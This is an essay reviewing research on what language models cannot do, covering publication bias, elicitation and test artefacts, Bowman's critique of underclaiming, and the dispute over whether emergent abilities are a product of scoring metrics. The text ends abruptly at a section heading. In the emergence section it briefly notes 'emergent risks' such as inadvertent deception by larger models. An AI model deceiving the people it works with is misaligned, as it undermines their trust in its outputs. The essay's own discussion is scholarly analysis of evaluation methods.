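# Papers on What Language Models Cannot Do, and the Pull to Publish Them

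## What a limitation paper is and what draws researchers to write one

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and that people use to answer questions, write code and solve problems. A limitation paper is a paper whose main finding is that language models fail at something that people thought or a company claimed they could do. Some of the most widely read papers on language models are limitation papers, and they have set off long disputes over whether the models can reason, plan, or apply what they have learned to new cases. It is still an open question whether findings of failure get more attention than their evidence justifies, but researchers do write about failure often. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, found that over 30% of papers on language models in early 2025 discussed limitations, though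 their count includes many papers whose main subject was something else.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) and its news coverage show how such a dispute begins. The researchers took 100 grade-school arithmetic problems from a standard test, changed the names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the new versions. Scores fell, and they fell much further when the team added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The team hypothesized that current models are incapable of "genuine logical reasoning" and imitate steps from their training data. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, though, the drop from the original problems to the renumbered ones was negligible. AppleInsider ran the headline "Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed because they cannot reason". MacRumors ran the milder "Apple Study Reveals Critical Flaws in AI's Logical Reasoning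 Abilities" (2024). AppleInsider's headline presented a hypothesis as proven, but the strong reading came from the paper's own abstract.

### How much a limitation paper can claim

The most modest claim a limitation paper can make is that a particular model failed a particular test. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim, and it does not go out of date. If a 2024 model made mistakes on arithmetic problems when their numbers were changed, that remains true of it even if later models solve them.

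A wider claim is that models of a certain kind lack an ability. To support it, a researcher needs a test that measures the ability, some assurance that nothing else caused the failure, and a reason to think the tested models represent the untested ones. The forum essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a response to a later Apple paper, describes a form such arguments have taken for sixty years. The critic concedes that neural networks do impressive things in practice, shows that they fail in a theoretical or toy setting, and infers that the impressive performance is an illusion built on memorised examples. The essay's oldest example is Minsky and Papert's demonstration in the late 1960s that a single-layer network cannot compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The demonstration was correct, but it did not cover networks with more layers.

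The strongest claim is that no model of the kind can ever succeed. Nobody can test models that do not exist yet, so defenders of this claim rely on a proof or a conceptual argument, and these depend heavily on definitions. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, a critique of exaggerated reports of failure, Bowman (2021) examines Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thesis that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". He accepts the argument if "meaning" is a relation between language and a reality outside language. But he points out that, on that definition, the argument gives no basis for predicting how well a model will translate or answer questions, since those tasks take place wholly in text. Collins also makes a conceptual argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He grants that computers can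 make discoveries in closed domains with clean data or fixed rules, but argues that science requires membership of a community that coins new language for unforeseen problems.

Strong claims also tend to lose their qualifications by the time they reach readers. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* covered a mathematical paper, not yet peer reviewed, by Vishal and Varin Sikka. Vishal Sikka told Wired that "a pure LLM has this inherent limitation", but added that engineers can build components around the model that overcome the limitation. An AI agent usually consists of a model and such components, so the limit does not apply to agents as simply as the headline suggests.

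Past claims that language models will never be able to do something have a poor reputation. The forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes a recurring pattern in which someone makes such a claim and the next version of the model proves it wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about new claims, although people probably remember the refuted predictions better than the ones that still stand.

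### Publication bias and the three pulls

Publication bias is the over-representation of one kind of result in the published record because researchers are more likely to write it up and journals are more likely to accept it. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that does nothing, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. On average, one team will see an effect. If only that team publishes, readers will think the drug works, even though the team reported its result honestly. Something similar can happen with language models. A researcher who tries forty puzzles and writes up only the three the model fails gives a false impression of how often it fails, even if those three results are accurate. A company that demonstrates only the model's three best answers makes it look more capable than it is.

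It matters which results people have a reason to prefer. A pull is an incentive, such as attention, citations, funding or conviction, that leads people to seek, write up and spread one kind of result more than another. Three pulls affect research on language models.

Researchers have incentives to report that a model or method works. Companies that sell models gain from such findings, and so do academics testing methods they invented. These incentives show up publicly as hype. Bowman thinks hype is worst in corporate publicity and the press but finds it in research too, citing a prominent 2018 paper on machine translation that claimed human parity. Several later studies judged that claim overstated.

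The alarm pull is the incentive to find that a model is dangerous or misbehaves. Safety researchers and their funders may gain from such a finding, as may reporters looking for a frightening story. The developer may gain too, since a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one. Bowman noted in 2021 that a single foundation had put more than $200 million into research on catastrophic risks from AI. This funding shows a possible motive, but not whether it has distorted any result.

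The limitation pull favours findings that a model fails or that a claimed ability is not real. Different kinds of researchers may benefit from it. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a university group can publish a striking failure of a system it could never have trained. Bowman suggests that some researchers stress limitations in the hope of discouraging harmful deployments, and that this is one source of "underclaiming", his term for exaggerating what systems cannot do. Others have defended a position for years. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus writes that he has been "harping on reasoning" as a weakness of deep learning since at least 2012, and he welcomes a new review of reasoning failures as support. His long commitment gives him a reason to notice such papers, but it does not mean he is wrong about them.

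Companies may have motives as well. Aragon Research's *Apple Challenges AI Reasoning Claims in New Study* suggested that Apple, largely absent from generative AI, might be presenting itself as the cautious voice in an excitable field. That is an analyst firm's guess and deserves little weight. The news media's interest is easier to see. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple's researchers reported that models trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary ones on easy puzzles, did better on moderately hard ones, and collapsed on the hardest. BGR's *Breakthrough Apple study shows advanced reasoning AI doesn’t actually reason at all* (2025) left out the middle result. A year later, in *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, Allan (2026) treated the dispute itself as news, introducing another such study with the remark that it was causing controversy on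 Reddit.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models regularly warn against inferring ability from good results, but almost never against inferring inability from bad ones. They suspect this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to restrain people who see human qualities in a chatbot, but they still consider it a bias.

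None of this establishes that limitation papers receive undue attention. People may attend to failures because failures are informative. When companies and their investors expect a system to succeed, they learn much more from a clear failure than from another success. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) explained the stir this way, noting that the industry had staked its hopes for superintelligence on reasoning. Bowman, who complains about exaggerated claims of failure, concedes that readers are rational to doubt good benchmark scores because disappointment has so often followed them. The science also remains "far from settled", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), so a well-made test that a model fails is worth reading about. Both explanations predict that limitation papers will be popular,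 but they differ on whether those papers would still draw more attention than papers of equal quality that report success.

### What a failure shows, and what a success shows

Judging whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion requires separating what a model did from what it can do. Psychologists and linguists call these performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can fall below competence, as when a student panics in an exam, or exceed it, as when a student cheats.

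Researchers debate whether the distinction between competence and performance suits machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) gives it a concrete sense, in which competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words and performance in what it writes when questioned. Researchers can compare the two. A model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence may choose wrongly, even though it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. The question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, a skill the researcher did not mean to test.

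Some of the best evidence for hidden competence comes from studying a network's internal workings. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The model had already formed a circuit that solved the problem in general, but it kept getting new sums wrong until it lost the answers it had memorised earlier.

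A test artefact is a failure caused by the test's design rather than the model's lack of ability. The crudest example is an unsolvable question, and another is a question whose answer is longer than the model can output. Comparisons with people can produce subtler artefacts. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

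Some disputes over limitations are harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models matched people at analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability for analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. The two sides agree on the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested, and more data of the same kind won't settle that question.

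Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, such as giving it clearer instructions, worked examples, tools, several attempts, or more room to work. It matters especially for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Testers can set how much reasoning these models may write, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that allowing more raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. A model that fails under a low limit may therefore be failing because of the limit, not because it lacks the ability.

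A failure is usually weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. One good instance is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, a tester would have to rule out every prompt and setting that might have worked. Gwern (2020), an independent writer who experimented heavily with OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail him, a different prompt or setting eventually worked. In the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one participant explained that a model with its randomness set to zero can return the same wrong answer every time, even on a question it would almost always get right if the tester drew several samples and ranked them.

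A wrong answer can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a right answer is that the model has it. Suppose a test has one question. Let *e* be the chance that a model with the ability shows it on this test, and *g* the chance of a right answer without the ability, by luck or memory. A model without the ability fails with probability 1 − *g*, and a model with it fails with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*). A failure should therefore raise the odds that the ability is missing by the ratio of the two, 1/(1 − *e*). If the test brings out the ability half the time, this factor is only 2. A right answer raises the odds that the ability is present by a factor of (1 − *e*) + *e*/*g*, which is about 50 when *e* is one half and *g* is 1 in 100.

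The formulas also show when to take a failure seriously. Careful elicitation raises *e*, and when *e* is 95%, a single failure counts for a factor of 20. Adding questions helps less than one might expect, because if a hundred questions share an unsuitable format, a model can fail them all for that one reason.

The inference from success breaks down when *g* is high. With a true-or-false question, *g* is one half, and the factor of 50 shrinks to 1.5. Rambler's *Эксперимент показал, что по-настоящему думать ИИ научится очень нескоро*, a Russian news report, describes such a test at Washington State University. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business journals had been supported, and in 2025 it was right 80% of the time. Correcting for guesses at even odds reduces that to 60%. Even 60% is generous, because ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses as false.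 At least about 72% of the hypotheses must therefore have been true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that.

Memory also raises *g*. A model may have memorized answers because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination in their arithmetic study because 21 of the 25 models scored better on the original, published problems than they typically did on the altered versions. Like the cheating student's right answer, a right answer that results from contamination reveals almost nothing about whether the model could solve a fresh problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly holds that a single test result, whether a pass or a failure, does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

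Critics of the models have a fair reply to arguments about elicitation. If every failure is blamed on the prompt, no failure can count as evidence against a model. A tester who knows the answer and rewords the question until the model gives it may be supplying part of the solution. People who rely on a model at work get its ordinary performance, so an ability that appears only under expert prompting is of limited use to them. This reply supports claims that models are unreliable much better than claims that they lack an ability altogether.

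Between 2017 and 2026, researchers disputed seven sets of findings in which these difficulties recur: adversarial reading tests, the sudden "emergence" of abilities in larger models, facts that models learn in only one direction, planning, altered school math problems, Olympiad proofs, and Apple's puzzles. The same questions apply to each. What did the researchers test, on which models, and how hard did they try to elicit the ability? Did they conclude that those models had failed, that such models lack an ability, or that no such model could ever have it? Which criticisms held up? How did later models do on the same test or a fair successor to it? What part of the original finding survived?

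## Adversarial reading tests, 2017 to 2022, and the charge of underclaiming

In 2017 researchers often used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, to measure how well a program could read. It contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph, so a program only has to mark where it starts and ends. The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in a program's answer overlap with those in the correct one. The best program at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so programs seemed to read almost as well as people.

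Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, asked whether reading comprehension programs understood a paragraph or only looked for words that resembled the question. The programs were far simpler than modern chatbots. Most were neural networks trained from scratch on SQuAD, and all of them only picked out answers. Later papers treated these programs' failures as evidence about language models in general.

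### How the test worked

One SQuAD paragraph reports that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" A program, BiDAF, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The sentence is irrelevant to the question, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

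Software wrote the first draft of each such sentence. It first changed the question so that a statement built from it could not answer the original. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. The software then picked a false answer of the same grammatical type, here "Central Park", and combined it with the changed question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five paid online workers each corrected the grammar, and three more removed any version that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. The researchers tried every remaining version on the program and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

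On 1,000 questions, the average score of sixteen published programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Every program's score fell sharply, including those of twelve programs that Jia and Liang had not used while developing the test. In a milder version, they added one approved sentence at random, without first testing it on the program, and the average was still only about 46.6, calculated from the scores they give for each program.

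People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence and to 79.5 with the worst of several. Most of the larger drop came from choosing the worst case, because people make occasional mistakes, and the more groups answer a question, the more likely one of them is to get it wrong. People and programs also made different mistakes. When the four programs studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong one from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

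The failures are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the test. The researchers also checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question.

Researchers could not improve these programs' performance by rewording a prompt, but they could retrain them. Jia and Liang retrained one version of BiDAF with distracting sentences added to its training data, and its score on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the set of false answers and moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph. On this test the retrained program scored 39.2, only slightly better than the original program's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject false answers from the original set.

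Jia and Liang concluded that no published open-source program was robust to added sentences, and they thought it unlikely that "existing systems" truly understood language. Their evidence supports the first conclusion well. Whether the second is true depends on what counts as understanding. Both conclusions are about the systems of 2017.

### Old results cited as current

Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* appeared online in 2021 and in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in 2022. He accepts the 2017 findings and thinks the field needed them, but he objects to how later researchers used them. From 2018, developers increasingly pretrained their networks, training them on a large body of ordinary text before training them on a particular task. Bowman compared ReasoNet, the best of the 2017 programs on the original questions, with two pretrained systems,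 BERT and XLNet, whose scores he took from tests by Xiang Zhou and colleagues. The pretrained systems did much better on the altered paragraphs.

| | Original questions | One random added sentence | Worst of several added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People (2017) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

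In two years the error rate on the altered paragraphs had fallen by about half, but a random sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about 3 for people. Bowman writes that there is no reason to expect the failures of current systems to resemble those of 2017 in size or in kind. His table supports the claim about size but is less convincing about kind, and he says he knows of no results for newer models. His main point still holds, because a score from 2017 doesn't measure how a system performs in 2021.

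Papers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 scores without saying which systems had produced them. Bowman's main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which cites the scores to support the claim that when "current deep learning systems" are given material unlike their training data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". A reader would naturally think this described the systems of 2020, and perhaps a permanent feature of neural networks.

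Bowman also names a review by Han Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reports that the added sentences lowered the scores of "16 state-of-art reading comprehension models". BERT had been available for almost a year by then. The sixteen programs were recent when Jia and Liang tested them, and the review gives the date of their paper, so the phrase looks more careless than false. Bowman found these examples among highly cited papers. They show that the mistake happened but not how common it was, because he doesn't report how many papers he read or what share of them made it.

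Researchers could also give an outdated picture by testing old models themselves. Bowman randomly selected ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, another conference in the field. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper's publication was nearly three years. In a similar check of a conference in late 2021, the gap was two years.

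He grants that some delay is justified, since careful analysis is slow and reproducing a known effect requires the model that showed it. But newer models often ran on nearly the same code and could give very different results. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers who survey this literature will compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, and may come to doubt the successes.

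*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model named in a publication was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. The audit treats this delay as a problem only when a conclusion's wording implies something about current systems. By that standard, Jia and Liang's paper is still sound, but Linzen's sentence was already out of date when he published it.

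Bowman found that researchers stretched conceptual arguments too. Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz cited Bender and Koller's thesis that a model trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, and treated it as evidence of a defect that their new training technique could repair. But the new technique also trains a model on form alone, so it cannot help if the thesis is right.

### Test sets built from a model's mistakes

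In adversarial data collection, researchers build a test entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. Typically, people write questions while watching the model's answers and have an incentive to find ones it fails. Yixin Nie and colleagues published a well-known test of this kind, Adversarial NLI, in 2020.

Bowman argues that a model's score on a test built from its own mistakes is meaningless as a measure of absolute ability. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and a researcher keeps only the other 1%, the model scores zero on the resulting test. A model that answered half of the questions correctly would also score zero on a test built this way. The scores show only that each model makes some mistakes.

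Adversarial tests also distort comparisons between models. A second model that is also right 99% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 99% on the first model's failures. The test would make two equally good models look very different. In the slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls this a ranking artefact, in which models similar to the target score badly whatever their ability. He adds that the same method could give a careful person a score of zero. People reasonably disagree about some questions of language, and a researcher could keep only those on which that person disagrees with the majority.

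Bowman and Dahl (2021) had earlier explained why these tests were attractive. Models with known flaws were scoring so highly on ordinary benchmarks that better models had little room to stand out. Adversarial tests guaranteed low scores again, but they obscured the abilities researchers wanted to measure, and were not necessarily more representative just because they were harder.

Bowman shows how researchers draw general claims from such scores. Alon Talmor and colleagues used results from Adversarial NLI to state that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that no actual language understanding takes place in systems built on language models, relying partly on data that other researchers had filtered with weaker models.

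The 2017 reading test has less of this flaw, because Jia and Liang drew their questions at random and only afterwards chose among a handful of added sentences. They also ran an extreme version that selected much more heavily, using a search procedure to string together ten words, regardless of grammar, to mislead one chosen program. The version of BiDAF that misread the Super Bowl paragraph scored 2.7 on nonsense built to mislead it, but 60.9 on nonsense built to mislead one of the other programs. The choice of target mattered much less with grammatical sentences. BiDAF scored 34.2 on those picked to mislead it and between 37.4 and 39.1 on those picked to mislead the other three programs. The 2.7 mostly reflects the search, while the scores in the thirties reflect a weakness in the program.

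Bowman still sees uses for adversarial collection, such as gathering training data and learning how a model goes wrong. For benchmarks, he recommends a slower process in which researchers decide which features of language matter, hire careful people to collect a representative sample, and check every item thoroughly.

### The harms and the remedies

Bowman expects underclaiming to damage the field first. Researchers who believe outdated reports of failure will spend time on problems newer systems have already solved, and funders and reporters who notice the errors will trust the field less.

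Bowman also thinks underclaiming makes it harder to limit the harm that systems do now. Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that is biased against women, and a researcher objects that the model doesn't understand language. The company can see that the model works for its purposes, so it may ignore the researcher's other warnings, including the accurate one about bias. This is plausible, but Bowman cites no company that reacted this way. He also fears that people who underestimate present systems will prepare too late for stronger ones.

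Bowman's simplest remedy is for reviewers to demand as much evidence for negative claims as for positive ones. He also proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was a deliberate attempt to trick that model or one like it. Under this rule, Linzen would have had to mention that the failing systems predated pretraining and that the sentences were added to mislead them. Bowman deliberately limits the rule to failures. Researchers are likely to repeat a test that succeeded on each new generation of models, but they seldom repeat one that failed, so an outdated report of failure can go uncorrected for years. To change this, he wants software that makes it easy to rerun an old analysis on a new model, along with better benchmarks and better forecasts of what larger models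 will do.

The problem continued after his paper, at least in applied research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, the strongest model in the median paper trailed the best one available at the time of testing by 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point estimate is rough because most papers don't say when the testing took place, so the auditors assumed it was six months before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model the index covers, the median gap was 3.52 points. The auditors also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a class rather than the model tested.

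### Why researchers might understate what systems can do

Bowman attributes much underclaiming to a well-meant reaction against hype. His acknowledgements thank contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for research on AI risk, among others whose conversation helped him develop the paper. One reader of a draft agreed with his criticisms of particular papers but thought he had misjudged the motive. The reader argued that academics understate earlier work in many fields, including those with no hype to fight. Someone with a new method wants existing methods to look poor and the problem it solves to look real and unsolved. People also cite carelessly. Once a paper becomes the customary reference for a point, they cite it without rereading it, and they go on citing even retracted papers.

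This account fits several of Bowman's examples better than his own does. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues cited the 2017 reading test in a paper that presented an improved version of BERT. It would be odd for someone fighting hype to announce that language systems fail at something and then offer one that succeeds. Jang and Lukasiewicz also had a technique to promote. Xu and colleagues were summarising many attacks on many kinds of system, and may simply have repeated an old description.

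Another participant gave an example in which researchers understated the performance of a rival system. The developers of Delphi, a model for ethical judgements, reported that it scored 91% while GPT-3 scored 52%, about the level of chance. According to this participant, GPT-3 reached about 84% once the developers improved the prompt and included a few worked examples, but their abstract left this result out. Prompting a competing model poorly makes a new method look better, which benefits researchers whatever they think about hype.

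Bowman largely agreed. He had cut a discussion of some of these motives from an earlier draft, partly to save space and partly because a charitable account was less likely to alienate the researchers he was criticising. He conceded that the result was a little too charitable. But he pointed out that a large and growing share of the field's papers analyse existing models or build datasets. These papers promote no new method, so any understatement in them needs a different explanation.

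Those papers would therefore be the best place to look for evidence. If researchers understate abilities mainly to promote new methods, the mistakes should cluster in papers that introduce a method, and should be about as common in unhyped fields such as numerical analysis. If they are reacting to hype, the mistakes should also be frequent in analysis papers, and should increase as public claims about AI become more extravagant. If the cause is careless citation, papers should repeat outdated successes as often as outdated failures. A researcher could test this by counting how often papers repeat the 2018 claim of human parity in translation without mentioning its critics, and how often they repeat the 2017 reading scores without mentioning BERT. Neither Bowman nor his critic made such a count.

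Gringras and Salahshoor tested a related prediction. If researchers who wanted to find failures had picked weak models, the models in papers with negative conclusions should trail the best available model by more than those in papers with positive conclusions. The models in negative papers trailed by 0.29 points less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 less to 0.20 more, so the auditors detected no difference. This counts somewhat against deliberate selection and is what one would expect if cost, limited access and slow publication affected all researchers equally. But the audit covers only the models researchers tested, not the old results they cited, and the auditors say they do not know why researchers chose those models.

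## Whether emergent abilities are a product of the metric

Bowman's remedies included better forecasting of what larger models would do. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that, for some tasks, nobody could make such forecasts by studying small models. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of scores against model size, scores for an emergent ability stay at the level of guessing and then suddenly climb.

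This was surprising because other measurements changed steadily. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Developers had found that loss falls smoothly as they add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They call these regularities scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. OpenAI built GPT-3 in sizes from about 100 million to 175 billion parameters. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that its scores on multi-digit addition were roughly random until the model reached 13 billion parameters, when they jumped. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

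Wei and colleagues give an example of a reported failure that turned out to be temporary. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, given one worked example, scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design. Wei and colleagues called tasks that models still fail "prime candidates for future emergence".

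### A promise and a warning

If new abilities appear as models grow, a company has a reason to pay for a larger model even when it can't predict what it will do. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that work on emergence "incentivizes scaling language models". Most of them worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, companies that had built several of the models they discussed.

The same claim is frightening if the new ability is dangerous, since a developer might not think to test for it. Wei and colleagues discuss "emergent risks" such as inadvertent deception. In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a summary for a Stanford institute, Wei and Bommasani ask about new risks and new applications in consecutive sentences. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, describes emergent abilities as a driving force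 in discussions of both the potential and the risks of language models.

The idea of emergence was therefore useful both to people promoting language models and to people warning about them, which may help explain its popularity. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper. The claim could still be true, and the argument against it was about how abilities were measured.

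### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from how researchers graded answers. All-or-nothing scoring counts the whole answer as wrong if any step or token (a word, part of a word or digit) is wrong. If an answer has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*ⁿ.

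| Chance that each step is right | Whole answer right, 5 steps | Whole answer right, 255 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 59% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 77% |

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs takes 255 moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve it about 8% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would solve it about 77% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished puzzles would see a large jump, even though accuracy per move rose by less than one percentage point.

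Schaeffer and colleagues connect *p* to model size through the scaling laws. The loss on a single token is −ln *p*, so the all-or-nothing score equals e^(−*n* × loss). The score stays close to zero while the loss is well above 1/*n*, reaches 37% when the loss equals 1/*n*, and keeps rising as the loss falls further. A longer answer requires a lower loss to reach the same score, so its score starts to rise only at a larger model size.

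The formula explains the long flat stretch better than the steepness of the climb. If loss falls as a simple power of model size, and the chart shows size on a logarithmic scale, lengthening the answer moves the curve to the right but does not make it steeper. The steepness depends on how quickly the error rate falls as models grow. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a considerable improvement, even if it looks slight, because the model makes a tenth as many errors.

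Small test sets can make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get a five-digit answer fully right about three times in 10,000. On a test of 100 questions it will almost certainly score zero, and a researcher may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer has only one step. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 30% to 45% still gets 0, but a further rise to 55% changes the grade to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score rises sharply.

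Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent. A model that makes a mistake early in a calculation may get every later step wrong, or it may correct the mistake. They use the formula to show that smooth improvement can produce a chart like the published ones, and they test the explanation separately.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

They first tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then graded the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model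 beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

The experiment shows that one set of answers can produce either kind of curve. It is less convincing about the curve's true shape, because there was no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four points with a gap that wide can't establish whether the rise is smooth or sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors and a major source of Wei and colleagues' examples. They found that over 92% of the cases Wei had labelled by hand as emergent appeared under two metrics: the multiple-choice grade and exact string match, which requires the whole output to be identical to the correct answer. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics. If most tasks use them, most of the jumps would appear under them even if grading made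 no difference.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test using the public BIG-Bench outputs of Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

They also warned that anyone who looks through enough charts will find some jumps by chance. They counted at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at about a million. Those figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for chance to produce some jumps.

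Finally, the researchers created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that this happened in every published case.

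The paper weakens a claim about large models, but it also gives small models more credit than they had received. Small models had seemed to fail completely at arithmetic partly because the grading hid what they got right.

### Why jumps in whole answers still matter

Someone who needs the answer to a sum has little use for four correct digits out of five. Edit distance is also a strange measure of arithmetic. If each digit is one token and the right answer is 4,000, 9,000 needs one correction while 3,999 needs four, even though it is only 1 less than the right answer. Smooth improvement on a measure like this may be progress that no user would notice.

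A comment in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* makes this point with an imaginary dialogue about bits per character, a measure closely related to loss. One speaker can say how much computing time another small reduction will require, but has no idea how much economic value the reduction will create or how low the number must go to support a large business.

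Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this objection. They treat task and metric as separate choices, and say that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. If people want the entire answer to be correct, all-or-nothing scoring measures the right thing, and usefulness does jump even when accuracy on each step improves gradually.

This also matters for the alarm about emergence. Suppose an attack on a computer network requires 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the attack works about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it works about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. The danger would still arrive quickly, but a researcher who measured the separate steps could anticipate it, while one who recorded only completed attacks would get little warning.

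### Thresholds that remain under other metrics

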